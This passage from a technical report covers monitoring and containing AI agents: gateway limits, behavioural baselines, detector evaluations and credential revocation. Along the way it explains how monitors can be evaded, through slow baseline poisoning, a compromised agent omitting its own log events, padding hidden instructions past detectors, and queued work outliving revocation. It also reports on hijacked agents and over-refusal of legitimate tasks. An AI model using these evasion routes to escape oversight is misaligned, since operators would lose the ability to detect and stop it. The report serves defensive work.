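A gateway can enforce a running total if all the data passes through it and it decides on one request at a time. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that Muruaga's damage budgets, for example, depend on both conditions. Suppose S has read 40 of its 50 permitted rows and sends two requests for ten rows at the same time. If the gateway checks both against a total of 40, it allows both, and S ends up with 60 rows. The gateway has to reserve the first ten rows before it considers the next request.

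If data leaves through several gateways, no single gateway has the total, so a central component has to add up their records. That component could refuse further requests, but each gateway would then have to wait for its answer.

The right limit may also be uncertain. After a courier loses a lorry-load of parcels, S might legitimately need 600 rows in an hour. Refusing at 400 would cut off customers when they most need help. The operator could have the verifier report at 400, so that a person can investigate, and have the gateway refuse at 1,000.

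#### Sequences

Zhou and Zhang emphasise that a check on sequences works only if the monitor records every step. An agent can write a script that commits untested code and then use a tool to run it. A tool gateway records a request to run a file, while the kernel records the commit. In ActPlane's tests, three tool-call monitors caught almost none of the violations that agents had hidden in other files. The kernel monitor still detected them, although it could not have determined whether an email was appropriate. Combining the two kinds of record usually means sending both to a verifier.

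Noyan tested refusing dangerous combinations of permissions before a task starts, so that the system would not have to track sequences. When the step that infers each task's permissions was bypassed, these prohibitions blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments of the invented company. An agent may need to read customer data and send external email, for example, without ever emailing the data. Noyan concludes that the system has to check such combinations while the agent is working.

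Refusals also stop legitimate work. On AgentDojo, Sapien refused 54 calls in 388 runs on benign tasks. Only 17 of those refusals led to a permitted call, and 11 of the 20 runs with a refusal failed. Sapien still completed nearly as many tasks overall as an unrestricted agent, so refusing calls may be justified when the forbidden action is a payment or an email, which nobody can undo. For actions that are easy to undo, reporting the call instead of refusing it lets the work continue while someone checks the rule.

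#### Patterns across agents

If S writes a file that R later reads, S's enforcement point records only the write and R's records only the read. A central service could hold up every read until it had checked who wrote the file, but on a supercomputer with thousands of machines this would slow ordinary work, and stop all of it if the service failed. AEGIS instead sends the records to the verifier afterwards, so R may already have read the file when the alert appears.

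Reporting can also reveal a broken enforcement point. If the verifier finds that S connected to an outside address, the firewall has allowed a connection it should have refused. The verifier should therefore also check the lines marked "refuse" in S's profile, and the operator should treat any breach of them as a fault in the defences as well as a possible attack. This check helps most if the verifier's evidence comes from somewhere other than the enforcement point. If the tool gateway fails to apply a rule and also supplies the only log, the log may not show the failure.

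### Probing an agent against its declared capabilities

An operator can also test an agent before giving it real work. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that compares an agent's behaviour with its capability contract, a list of the skills the agent claims to have. Agents often use these contracts to choose which other agents to delegate tasks to, but the delegation process does not check whether the claims are accurate.

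AgentTrust uses a model to write three kinds of test question from the contract. An agent that reports current weather should answer a question about the weather in Paris and decline a request to schedule a meeting. The third kind is a near miss, such as "How much snow did Boston have last winter?", which sounds like the agent's job but requires historical records. For S, a near miss might be "How many parcels did the shop lose last month?", since S handles lost parcels but should not compile totals across customers.

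A second use of a model is to rate each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance. If the agent's internal records are available, AgentTrust also checks which tools it used:

| What the records show | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No violation | The rating of the answer stands |
| A declared tool, used for a question outside the agent's job | The rating falls by half |
| No tool used for a question that normally requires one | The rating becomes zero |
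| A tool that matches no declared skill | The rating becomes zero, and so does the agent's overall score |

The records matter because what an agent says can differ from what it does. Red Hat gives the example of an agent that politely declines a request after using an undeclared tool. A judge reading only the answer would rate it highly. Violations were most common on near misses, although Red Hat gives no rates.

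Red Hat lists three limits of AgentTrust. AgentTrust tests one question and answer at a time, so it would not find a note that S planted in memory for a later task. An agent with dozens of tools may not use all of them during the tests, which makes it hard to say which tools are normal. The model that judges the answers may have the same weaknesses as the agent. The contract is also a problem because the agent's developer usually writes it, and a vague claim such as "handles customer requests" leaves little that would count as a violation. The operator would do better to write the test contract from the agent's behaviour profile.

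AgentTrust does not yet intervene while an agent works, and passing its questions does not prove which agent answered them. Its probes can miss a hijack triggered by one particular ticket, so the method is better suited to detecting changes that affect an agent's behaviour generally, such as a new model. Clinton's incident agent, for example, began asking a second agent for code after such a change. A near-miss probe with a fault that only a code change could fix might have revealed this before the agent encountered such a fault in production.

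## Checking an agent against its past behaviour

If a corrupted tool description led the support agent S to read 8 rows per ticket instead of its usual 5, S would still be far below its profile's limit of 50, but a baseline of its past behaviour could reveal the change. To use a baseline, the operator has to decide what to measure, over what period, and how large a difference should raise an alarm.

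### From system calls to AI agents

This method predates language models. In 1996, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, defined a program's normal behaviour by the short sequences of system calls it makes. A program that does one job repeats the same sequences, and an intruder who makes it do something else is likely to produce new ones. The sequences stayed consistent while standard Unix programs ran normally, and deviations from them revealed several common intrusions through the mail program sendmail and the printing program lpr.

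The same method works in principle for an agent's tool calls. S's record might contain the sequence "read ticket, read memory, reply" thousands of times and never three replies in a row. A new agent has no such record, but its operators could create a substitute by running it through as many of its normal uses as possible and recording the results. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) did this with programs, in addition to tracing them in live use.

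Security teams now apply the idea to people and machines under the name user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). A UEBA product might compare an employee's logins and downloads with her past activity and that of colleagues in similar jobs.

### Scoring the support agent

An operator can measure which tools an agent uses, in what order and how quickly, as well as how much data it moves and where it sends the data. The most useful measure depends on the agent. Network destinations might reveal a lot about an agent with internet access, but they reveal little about S, which can connect to only two gateways.

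Suppose S handles 480 tickets in a 12-hour day, and the operator uses 90 days of records to calculate the mean and standard deviation of four measurements. The standard deviation describes how much a measurement usually varies from day to day. The table compares a normal day with one on which a corrupted tool description makes S collect too much:

| Measurement | Mean | Standard deviation | Normal day | Abnormal day |
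|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows read per ticket | 5 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 8 |
| New text sent to the model per ticket, in KB | 20 | 2 | 21 | 28 |
| Memory writes per 100 tool calls | 10 | 2 | 11 | 16 |
| Replies per ticket | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.2 |

A simple score divides each difference from the mean by the standard deviation, then combines the results:

distance = √( Σ ((xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)² )

Here xⱼ is the day's value for measurement j, μⱼ is its mean and σⱼ is its standard deviation. For the two days, this gives

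normal day: √(0.8² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.2

abnormal day: √(6² + 4² + 3² + 0²) ≈ 7.8

On the abnormal day, S stays within every limit in its profile. At 40 tickets an hour, it reads 320 rows an hour, and the profile requires a report only above 400.

If the four measurements were independent and followed bell curves, about 1% of normal days would have a distance above 3.6. Real measurements rarely meet both conditions, so it is safer to set the threshold using normal days that the operator left out of the baseline.

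Rows read and text sent are unlikely to be independent, because S sends the model what it reads. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for this:

D = √( (x − μ)ᵀ (C + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The matrix C describes how the measurements vary together, I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ prevents a measurement that has hardly ever changed from dominating the score. Suppose λ is negligible and rows and text have a correlation of 0.8. Accounting for this correlation lowers the abnormal day's distance from 7.8 to 6.8, because the extra rows partly explain the extra text. If S sent the same extra text without reading more rows, and nothing else changed, the correlation would instead raise the distance from 4.0 to 6.7, and the operator would want to know where the text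 came from.

#### Days, tickets and similar agents

Daily averages can hide a single hijacked ticket. If S reads 50 rows for one ticket instead of 5, the day's average rises only from 5 to about 5.09, an increase of 0.2 standard deviations. The operator therefore also needs a baseline for individual tickets, where 50 rows would stand out.

A single ticket contains too few actions for more elaborate measurements. Shavit found that runs in AgentDojo, the set of short tasks also used to test Sapien, were three to five calls long. He joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls to get enough behaviour to model. A detector that learned each session's normal behaviour as it went along did little better than guessing in shorter sessions of about 20 calls.

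Comparing an agent with similar agents helps the operator distinguish an attack from a change in the work. If the shop ran ten copies of S, a postal strike might make all ten read more tickets, so a rise in only one copy would be more suspicious. But if all ten used the same corrupted tool, they would change together, so the operator also needs to compare each copy with its own past behaviour.

### The AEBA specification

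*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) describes a detailed design for adapting UEBA to AI agents. In the version of 26 August 2026, the system that runs an agent records each action as a signed event. Hashes link the events, as in AEGIS's decision log. Each event also has a sequence number, so a gap in the numbers suggests that someone has removed part of the record. A collector checks the signatures, and an analyser calculates baselines and scores.

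AEBA also allows the agent to sign its own events and the host to forward them. This is risky because a compromised agent could leave out an action and give its number to the next one, leaving no gap in the numbering. The host should record and sign the events itself.

The analyser has to compare an agent's behaviour with two baselines. One covers a rolling period, for which Sharif recommends 24 hours, and the other covers a longer reference period of 90 days. Both baselines include at least the rate of events, the mix of event types, the number of different tools, the cost per task, the concentration of payments among recipients and, where relevant, the agent's usual working hours. An agent may belong to a peer group of similar agents, but a recognised authority has to sign the list of members so that a compromised agent can't join a group whose normal behaviour is less restricted.

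Each event receives a deviation score from 0, for behaviour that matches the baseline, to 1, for the largest deviation seen during the baseline period. One unusual day in that period can lower the scores of later attacks. Suppose a product divides S's distance by the largest distance in the baseline. If the largest is 4, the abnormal day scores the maximum of 1. If the baseline includes a day when a courier lost a lorry-load of parcels, with a distance of 12, the same abnormal day scores only 0.65. The operator should review unusual days before including them in the baseline.

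AEBA combines several components into the score but leaves their weights to each developer. Two products could therefore score the same event differently, and a threshold that works for one may not work for the other. Sharif recommends adding randomness to detection thresholds to make it harder for an attacker to stay just below them.

In Sharif's main example, a shopping agent makes 95% of its payments through Stripe, typically for about $40, and produces eight events a minute. A hidden instruction makes it attempt $5,000 payments through another service to a recipient it has never paid. It produces 15 events in 30 seconds, all payments, and the analyser recommends suspending it. If all 15 payments went through before the suspension, the loss would be $75,000. The example shows how several weak signals add up, but a declared limit of $500 per payment would have blocked the first attempt.

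AEBA is one author's proposal and has no endorsement from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF lists Sharif's first version, from April 2026, as an individual draft with no publication stream. The August version is due to expire on 27 February 2027. It reports no tests and omits the exact format for baseline records, which different products would need in order to exchange them reliably. If a supplier claims to follow AEBA, the buyer still has to ask how well the product detects attacks.

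### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and an attacker hijacks one of them. A detector catches 99% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. On an average day, it produces

true alarms: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

There are about 100 false alarms for each true one. If each takes ten minutes to check, staff spend almost 17 hours a day on false alarms. In general, if π is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate, then

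share of alarms that are true = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For the same company, lowering f has this effect:

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 normal sessions. Better detection would hardly help, because at the original rate even catching every hijacked session would leave 100 false alarms for each true one. By the same calculation as for AEGIS, the company would need about 30,000 normal sessions without an alarm to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. That is only three days of traffic, but someone has to be confident that none of those sessions was an attack.

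Intrusion detection researchers have known about this statistical effect since Stefan Axelsson described it in 2000, but it often doesn't show up in tests of agent monitors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven published evaluations. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

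When Abbasi and colleagues tested their own detectors, one gave a randomly chosen hijacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one 88% of the time. But if attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alarms would come from hijacked sessions.

The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of normal work being monitored. The same detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary sessions, but 39% of harmless sessions that resembled attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, between 3.9% and 11.7% of its alarms would be correct, depending on the mix of harmless sessions. A supplier's false alarm rate is therefore of little use unless the supplier also describes the normal sessions used to measure it.

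Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but probably by less than if their mistakes were independent, because a legitimate but unusual session can look suspicious to both. If their mistakes were independent and each wrongly flagged 1% of normal sessions, both would flag only one normal session in 10,000. If each caught 99% of hijacked sessions and their misses were also independent, both would flag 98% of hijacked sessions. The operator should measure how often the two detectors flag the same normal sessions before relying on the combination.

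### Slow drift

An attacker can also try to change what counts as normal. Suppose someone sends S increasingly complicated tickets, so that it reads 2% more rows per ticket each day. After 90 days, the increase is

1.02⁹⁰ ≈ 5.9

S now reads almost 30 rows per ticket instead of 5, still below its limit of 50. The number changes by only 2% a day, so comparing it with a 24-hour baseline reveals almost nothing. Sharif calls this "baseline poisoning". To detect it, AEBA raises an alarm when the short and long baselines diverge.

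The 90-day baseline would expose this attack fairly soon. On day 20, S would read 7.4 rows per ticket, compared with an average of 5.2 over the preceding 90 days. The difference is more than four times the original standard deviation.

A more patient attacker could evade detection if the 90-day comparison period moves forward each day. If S's reads grew by 0.5% a day, each day's total would eventually be about 24% above the average for the preceding 90 days. S's daily reads normally have a standard deviation of 10%, so this is an increase of 2.4 standard deviations, below the example's threshold of 3.6. After a year, S would be reading six times as much as at the start.

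A fixed reference period prevents this. The operator chooses and reviews a period of normal work, then compares later behaviour with it. Sharif describes the 24-hour baseline as rolling but doesn't specify whether the 90-day one also moves, so an operator should ask the supplier. A fixed reference becomes outdated as the shop's work changes, and someone then has to approve a new one. Measuring rows per ticket instead of rows per day at least keeps ordinary business growth from looking like drift.

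Declared limits don't drift either, so with 2% daily growth, S would exceed the profile's reporting limit of 400 rows an hour on day 36. But Sharif acknowledges that a baseline cannot reveal harmful behaviour that stays within it.

### Why agents are harder to baseline than service accounts

A service account is a login for a program, such as one that copies a database at two o'clock every morning. Its behaviour hardly changes, so a new destination or a much larger copy stands out. An AI agent may handle a refund, a complaint in another language and a missing parcel within an hour, choosing different tools each time. The wider its job, the more its baseline of normal behaviour has to include.

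New tools can make an existing detector almost useless. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on sequences of tool calls, then hid some tool names during testing to simulate new tools. The detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of normal sessions when it knew all the tools and 73.7% when it knew none. Once about half the calls involved unfamiliar tools, it no longer outperformed simpler detectors. Randomly hiding some names during training kept the false alarm rate between 5% and 7%. The detectors' thresholds also failed on new kinds of work for other reasons, and the researchers recommend checking them on local traffic.

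Changes to an agent's model or prompt can alter its behaviour without adding a tool. AEBA requires signed records of new code, dependencies and model versions. If behaviour shifts suddenly without such a record, the analyser raises an alarm. This would help detect an attacker who secretly swapped S's model.

A signed record shows that a change went through the approved process, but not that the result is safe. For example, a signed record of the model update to Clinton's incident agent could have led staff to dismiss the agent's new behaviour as an expected effect. The operator should examine any changed behaviour before accepting it into a new baseline.

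An updated agent also has little history, so an attack soon after the update is harder to recognise. The operator can build some history before release with the method that Hofmeyr and colleagues used for Unix programs. The new version of S processes a varied set of old tickets in a test environment, with copies of its tools that don't send real emails. The results give the operator a provisional baseline and show which behaviours have changed.

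An agent with a narrow role is easier to check against its past behaviour. If S handled only late parcels, its usual sequence of calls would vary less, and the operator could collect enough examples for a baseline sooner. Splitting one general agent into several narrow ones gives the operator more baselines to maintain, but lets them detect smaller changes in each agent. The split also fits the segmentation described earlier, since each narrow agent needs fewer permissions.

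### Experiments on agents' records

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 report very different results. Some detectors learn only from normal behaviour, as a baseline does, while others also learn from examples of attacks. The last column of the table applies each false alarm rate to 10,000 normal sessions:

| Experiment | Data | Detection rate | False alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
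| Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, clinic agent | 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs | 96% | about 3% | about 330 |
| The same system, purchasing agent | 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs | 93% | about 6% | about 600 |
| Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, best detector on RAS-Eval | 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions | 93% | 7% | about 710 |
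| *AgentShield* (2026) | 525 normal samples in the test | 99% | 0% | 0 observed, up to 57 plausible |
| *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) | Records of several cooperating agents | 60% | 67% | about 6,670 |

The false alarm rates for TraceAegis are calculated from its reported precision, detection rate and accuracy, which imply that the test set had equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs. The results for each agent are from the language model that worked best with TraceAegis. The upper figure for *AgentShield* is the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate, given no false alarms in 525 independent samples. That is too few samples to show that the rate is as low as the one in 10,000 the company needs.

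TraceAegis gives the best evidence that baselines can work for narrow roles. It learns the usual order of tool calls from normal runs and divides those runs into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions for each unit, such as knee pain for an orthopaedic referral. TraceAegis checks a new run first for an unusual order of calls and then for a mismatch with these conditions. Both agents in its tests followed fairly fixed workflows, so the results may not carry over to a general assistant.

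Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company used to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers planted 140 abnormal sequences, and TraceAegis found 132. In one, a hidden instruction made the agent write its report before running the code to check it. The researchers don't report how many normal runs TraceAegis wrongly flagged at the company, so the trial doesn't show how much work its alarms would create.

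*AgentShield* learned from sessions in which an agent had called a decoy tool that no legitimate task needed. These calls label some attacks automatically, but the training examples exclude attacks that avoid the decoys. In the experiment on cooperating agents, a language model judged the records instead, and flagged normal workflows more often than malicious ones. Adding instructions and examples to its prompt made no difference.

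#### What the detectors learned

Several detectors learned features of the test data that may be absent from real traffic. Zavrak's detector first used only tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of the responses. When training and test sessions came from the same tasks, it ranked an attacked session as more suspicious than a normal one 90% of the time. On new tasks this fell to 64%, against 50% for guessing, so much of the original result came from recognising the tasks.

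Adding the text of the arguments and responses raised the result on new tasks to about 92% with a similar model. Baselines of tool counts and timings could therefore miss many attacks. For example, if S replied to the right customer at the usual speed but included the wrong information, the counts and timings would look normal. Even with the text, this detector caught only 37% of attacks that changed only a tool's inputs.

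Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors trained on one collection of agent records did no better than guessing on another. A text-based detector was almost perfect within each collection, but it had learned features such as the fixed wording of the attacks. Attackers could also manipulate what some detectors measured. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77% to 3%, though the researchers didn't check whether the attacks would still work with the longer text.

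#### Baselines compared with declared limits

Shavit directly compared a behavioural baseline with limits drawn from each task. He simulated 12 users with different habits and measured their tools, arguments and timing. The limits came from a plan that a language model wrote from the user's request before the agent read any outside data. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of normal calls, the two methods detected these shares of attack calls:

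| Attack | Baseline from earlier sessions | Plan for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Another person takes over the session | 24% | 5% |
| The user's behaviour gradually changes | 13% | 5% |
| A hidden instruction hijacks the agent | 7% | 76% |

The plan was much better than the baseline at detecting hijacked calls, because those calls didn't belong to the task. After a takeover, it was no better than guessing, since the new person's requests became the task and the agent was right to carry them out. Only the baseline contained information about the previous user, and it still missed three quarters of the calls made after a takeover.

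The sessions were synthetic and covered one kind of office work, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. None of these experiments followed a working agent through months of updates and changing tasks, when a baseline should be most useful and hardest to maintain. For the shop, the results support relying on S's profile to stop hijacked actions and using a baseline to look for changes that the profile cannot describe. Before letting the baseline's alarms trigger automatic action, the operator should run it silently on the shop's own traffic and count the false alarms.

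## Withdrawing trust from an agent

A verdict that the support agent S has broken its limits doesn't stop S. Other components have to act on the verdict, and S can keep working through any that haven't yet done so. The response has six steps:

1. Decide: The verifier or a person chooses a response and records the reason.
2. Signal: The service that issued S's credentials marks them as revoked and notifies the components that accept them.
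3. Enforce: Every enforcement point that S can reach starts refusing its requests. In the shop, these are the firewall, the tool gateway and the model gateway.
4. End open sessions: The gateways close S's existing connections and downloads, because many services check a credential only when a session starts.
5. Cancel delegated credentials: Permits that S gave to other agents stop working, and services hold any work that S left in a queue.
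6. Preserve evidence: The operator saves S's context, memory, files and logs.

Saving the evidence has to start before anyone shuts S down, since ending a program erases its working memory.

### Why an acknowledgement is not enough

An agent can keep its access even after the receiving system confirms that it has the revocation signal. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight gateways that cached an agent's permissions, with two receivers that each passed revocations on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked one receiver from contacting its gateways. It still acknowledged and stored every revocation, so the sender's records showed success, but 112 of the next 225 calls went through.

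In all 30 repetitions on each of two separate installations, 112 calls went through, because the experiment was designed so that the four gateways that missed the revocation handled that many. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a revocation isn't delivered, but doesn't measure how often delivery fails.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no monitor can tell from the receivers' records alone whether every gateway is enforcing the revocation, because those records look identical when one gateway isn't. The monitor needs a receipt from each gateway and a separate check of the files and databases for changes made despite the revocation. Even then, its result covers only the gateways on its list.

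In another test, an agent chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation didn't reach them, the agent made 344 more calls, which changed files or database records 145 times.

### Matching the response to the verdict

AEGIS, the monitoring system for supercomputing clusters, has four responses, one for each level of violation. The third column shows how the shop's operator might assign breaches to them:

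| Verdict | Response in AEGIS | Possible breach by S | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the agent's processor time and memory | Reading more than 400 ticket rows in an hour | Everything, more slowly |
| Moderate | Remove its access to shared storage | Leaving a file that another agent reads | Network connections and tool calls |
| Severe | Suspend its job | Repeatedly requesting other customers' tickets | Use of its credentials from elsewhere |
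| Critical | End its job and revoke its credentials | Connecting to an outside address | Completion of work that it has already handed over |

A severe response requires either strong evidence that the agent is compromised or a risk that delay will allow serious damage. An agent that reads 401 rows when its limit is 400 may just have more work than usual. A connection to an outside address justifies the most severe response immediately, because the firewall should have blocked it.

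Slowing the processor, the mildest response, suits supercomputers better than shops. It would barely hinder a thief copying tickets, because copying takes little processor time. For S, the gateway should limit rows or bytes per second instead. Even after S loses storage access, it might still be able to read a file it already has open, because Linux normally checks permissions when a program opens a file.

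Suspension is usually the best automatic response to incomplete evidence of compromise. It stops the agent's program, preserves its working memory and is easy to reverse. The operator should also suspend the agent's credentials, in case an attacker has copied them. If the operator has to shut the agent down, the safest order is to cut its network access, save its memory and then end the program.

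### How much a delay costs

Suppose an agent can send data out at a rate of at most q. If detection takes a time t₁ and the response takes a further t₂ to reach the enforcement points, then

loss ≤ q × (t₁ + t₂)

Adding a one-second response to the half-second detection time that Li and colleagues measured gives 1.5 seconds. The table compares this with two slower arrangements at 5 MB a second, leaving out the time they need for detection:

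| Arrangement | Delay | Maximum loss | Maximum loss with a 50 MB budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast detection and response | 1.5 seconds | 7.5 MB | 7.5 MB |
| A 15-minute token that nobody can recall | 15 minutes | 4.5 GB | 50 MB |
| A revocation list that gateways cache for a day | 24 hours | 432 GB | 50 MB |

The 24-hour delay comes from AEBA, the proposed standard for monitoring agents' behaviour. Sharif recommends that systems keep a local copy of the revocation records that is at most 24 hours old for highly critical work and seven days old for everything else. At 5 MB a second, a seven-day delay would allow a loss of 3 TB. A gateway that enforces revocation should not use these settings.

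The last column assumes that the segment's gateway refuses to send more than 50 MB. This limit works even if nobody detects the attack. At full speed, the agent reaches the limit in ten seconds, so revocation reduces the loss further only if detection and response together take less than ten seconds. The operator still has to revoke the agent, because a daily limit would let it send another 50 MB the next day.

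The budget also has to suit the data. At 200 bytes a record, the shop's 200,000 customer records take up only 40 MB, so a 50 MB budget would let the reporting agent R send them all. The formula doesn't help with actions that do their damage in one request, such as a large payment, so the gateway has to refuse those or hold them for approval.

### Ways to withdraw access

An operator can let credentials expire, publish a list of revoked ones, send a signal to the services that accept them, or cut the agent's connection:

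| Method | How long access can last | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Until the current credential expires | Agents depend on constant renewal |
| Revocation list | Until the gateway fetches a new list | A cached list may be hours old |
| Pushed signal | Usually seconds, if delivery works | A gateway may miss the signal |
| Cutting the connection | Until the firewall or host acts | Stolen credentials may work elsewhere |

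Certificate expiry is a good fallback because it works even if no signal arrives. At 5 MB a second, S could lose 18 GB before its one-hour certificate expired, compared with 300 MB for a one-minute certificate. But 1,000 agents with one-minute certificates would need 1.44 million renewals a day, and they would all stop if the identity service failed for more than a minute.

The shop has a simpler option because its tool gateway checks every request with the policy engine. The operator can change S's entry to "refuse" to block S's next call. This works only if the gateway doesn't cache earlier decisions. The operator should also cut S's connection and stop renewing its certificate, in case one of the other measures fails.

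#### The state of the signalling standards

Pushed signals now have common standards. On 16 September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of the Shared Signals Framework (SSF), which delivers security events between systems, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines events about sessions. *CAEP-Spec* (OpenID Foundation, 2025) allows a "session revoked" event to name one session or describe several by their properties. Companies first tested their products against the final standards that October (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025).

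The OpenID Foundation's rules for making products work together are still in draft. Its *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for events about revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet security rules. The draft's final public review began on 27 July 2026. The Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) records that on 15 September the working group agreed to revise the draft and start again, with a 15-day review followed by a 60-day one.

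A buyer should therefore ask what a product does when it receives a "session revoked" event. CAEP's event concerns sessions, but an agent may hold permits from other agents. Liu and colleagues had to write their own software to connect the two. They also found that polling, in which the receiver asks for new events, doesn't repair a failed push, because the sender stops listing an event as waiting once the receiver has acknowledged it.

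### Delegated permits and queued work

Suppose S gives a translation agent a permit to read one ticket. In AEBA, revoking an agent also revokes every agent below it in the chain of delegation, so revoking S would end the translator's access. This is safe, but too broad if the translator also works for R. *VERA* (2026) points out that ordinary certificate revocation cancels a credential rather than a particular delegation. Cancelling the translator's certificate would stop its work for R, but leaving it valid might let the translator finish S's job.

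Each permit should therefore record the agent and task it came from, so that the operator can cancel only the permits from S. The translator must not continue S's job with R's permit. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) would let a job continue after its permit is cancelled only if another valid authority independently covers it and the system explicitly records the switch.

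Another method makes permits lapse when the agent that granted them disappears. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), the parent agent must periodically prove that it is still running, which limits how long its descendants can outlive it. A brief loss of the parent's network connection could also stop every descendant.

An agent's queued work can still run after the operator revokes its access. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent reserves something with an outside service and queues a message to complete the reservation. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit, but a remote worker still reads the message and completes the reservation. In their tests, neither cancelling a task nor blocking new permits prevented an action that the agent had already scheduled. The action failed only when the service carrying it out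 also refused work from the revoked source.

For S, the mail gateway should hold every unsent reply from the compromised task, though emails already sent cannot be recalled. Zhu and Wang recommend reporting one of three results: the old authority can cause no further effects, it still can, or its status is unknown. If a service doesn't answer, the result is unknown.

### The cost of revoking the wrong agent

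A mistaken revocation stops legitimate work. If each of the 100 daily false alarms in the earlier company example ended a session that took staff half an hour to restore, restoring them all would take 50 hours of staff time a day.

Using a decoy credential is a strong sign of hostile intent, but not proof of it. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway revoked the access of any agent that used a decoy. It stopped three attacking agents at their first use, 39 to 59 seconds after they received the decoy, then refused their next 58 requests. Each agent had its own identity, so the others kept their access. In another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key found the decoy, chose to use it and lost its access. This was one case, so it doesn't give an error rate.

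Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage too. If S has sent a refund but not recorded it, the agent that takes over may send a second one. Giving each refund a unique number lets the payment service reject the duplicate. If the coding agent C has updated half the shop's servers, someone has to decide whether to finish the release or reverse it, because leaving the servers on different versions may be worse than either.

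An attacker can also provoke revocations to cause an outage. Suppose a planted instruction makes S request another customer's tickets. The gateway refuses, so no data leaks, but if each refusal shut down S, anyone could disable the support desk by sending a ticket with such an instruction. Ending only the task that contained the instruction would let S keep serving other customers.

*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to decide who gets access. The system refuses a request immediately if an agent that checks identities, certificates or threats rejects it. Granting access requires several agents to agree, so the paper concludes that one compromised agent among them can at worst cause a denial of service. That could still be disastrous for a hospital or a payment system. The system was right in 95% of its test decisions. At that rate, an agent making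 1,440 requests a day would face 72 wrong decisions, and a refusal in this design can lead to a revoked certificate.

### Who may revoke an agent

Automatic revocation is easiest to justify when the agent has clearly broken a declared limit and the response is narrow or reversible. A person should decide when the evidence is statistical, when stopping the agent would affect many users, or when a transaction is incomplete. For the shop, the division might look like this:

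| Situation | Automatic response | Decision for a person |
|---|---|---|
| S breaks a declared limit on one ticket | End that task and cancel its permits | Whether to reopen the ticket |
| S's credential appears on another machine | Revoke the credential | Whether S's own machine is safe |
| S's behaviour departs from its baseline | Save evidence and alert staff | Whether to suspend S |
| Many tasks break limits within an hour | Hold all replies for staff to review | Whether to shut S down |
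| C breaks a limit during a release | Block the next release | Whether to finish or reverse this one |

Holding replies limits the damage from provoked revocations while keeping S restricted. If the operator instead switched off automatic responses after a set number, an attacker could trigger that many and then start the real attack.

People are too slow to be the only defence. If someone takes ten minutes to answer an alert, an agent sending 5 MB a second can send 3 GB in that time. An automatic response should therefore contain the agent while the person decides what to do. Anyone on call should be able to stop an agent, but restarting it should need approval from someone who has seen the evidence.

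### Why other agents should not decide

OWASP recommends watchdog agents that check their peers, and an operator might let them revoke each other too. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026) suggests that agents would check least carefully when a trusted peer is hijacked. In its experiment, four agents played a cooperative game in which each solved one part of a password. Three used the model under test, and a script controlled the fourth. An agent could spend a coin to check another agent's part. Submitting a wrong password eliminated the agent that submitted it, but if no agent submitted a password, the game eliminated one at random.

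Chen compared how often the agents checked their partners with and without a memory of earlier games:

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks with a reliable partner | Reduction | Checks after one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% | 2.8 |
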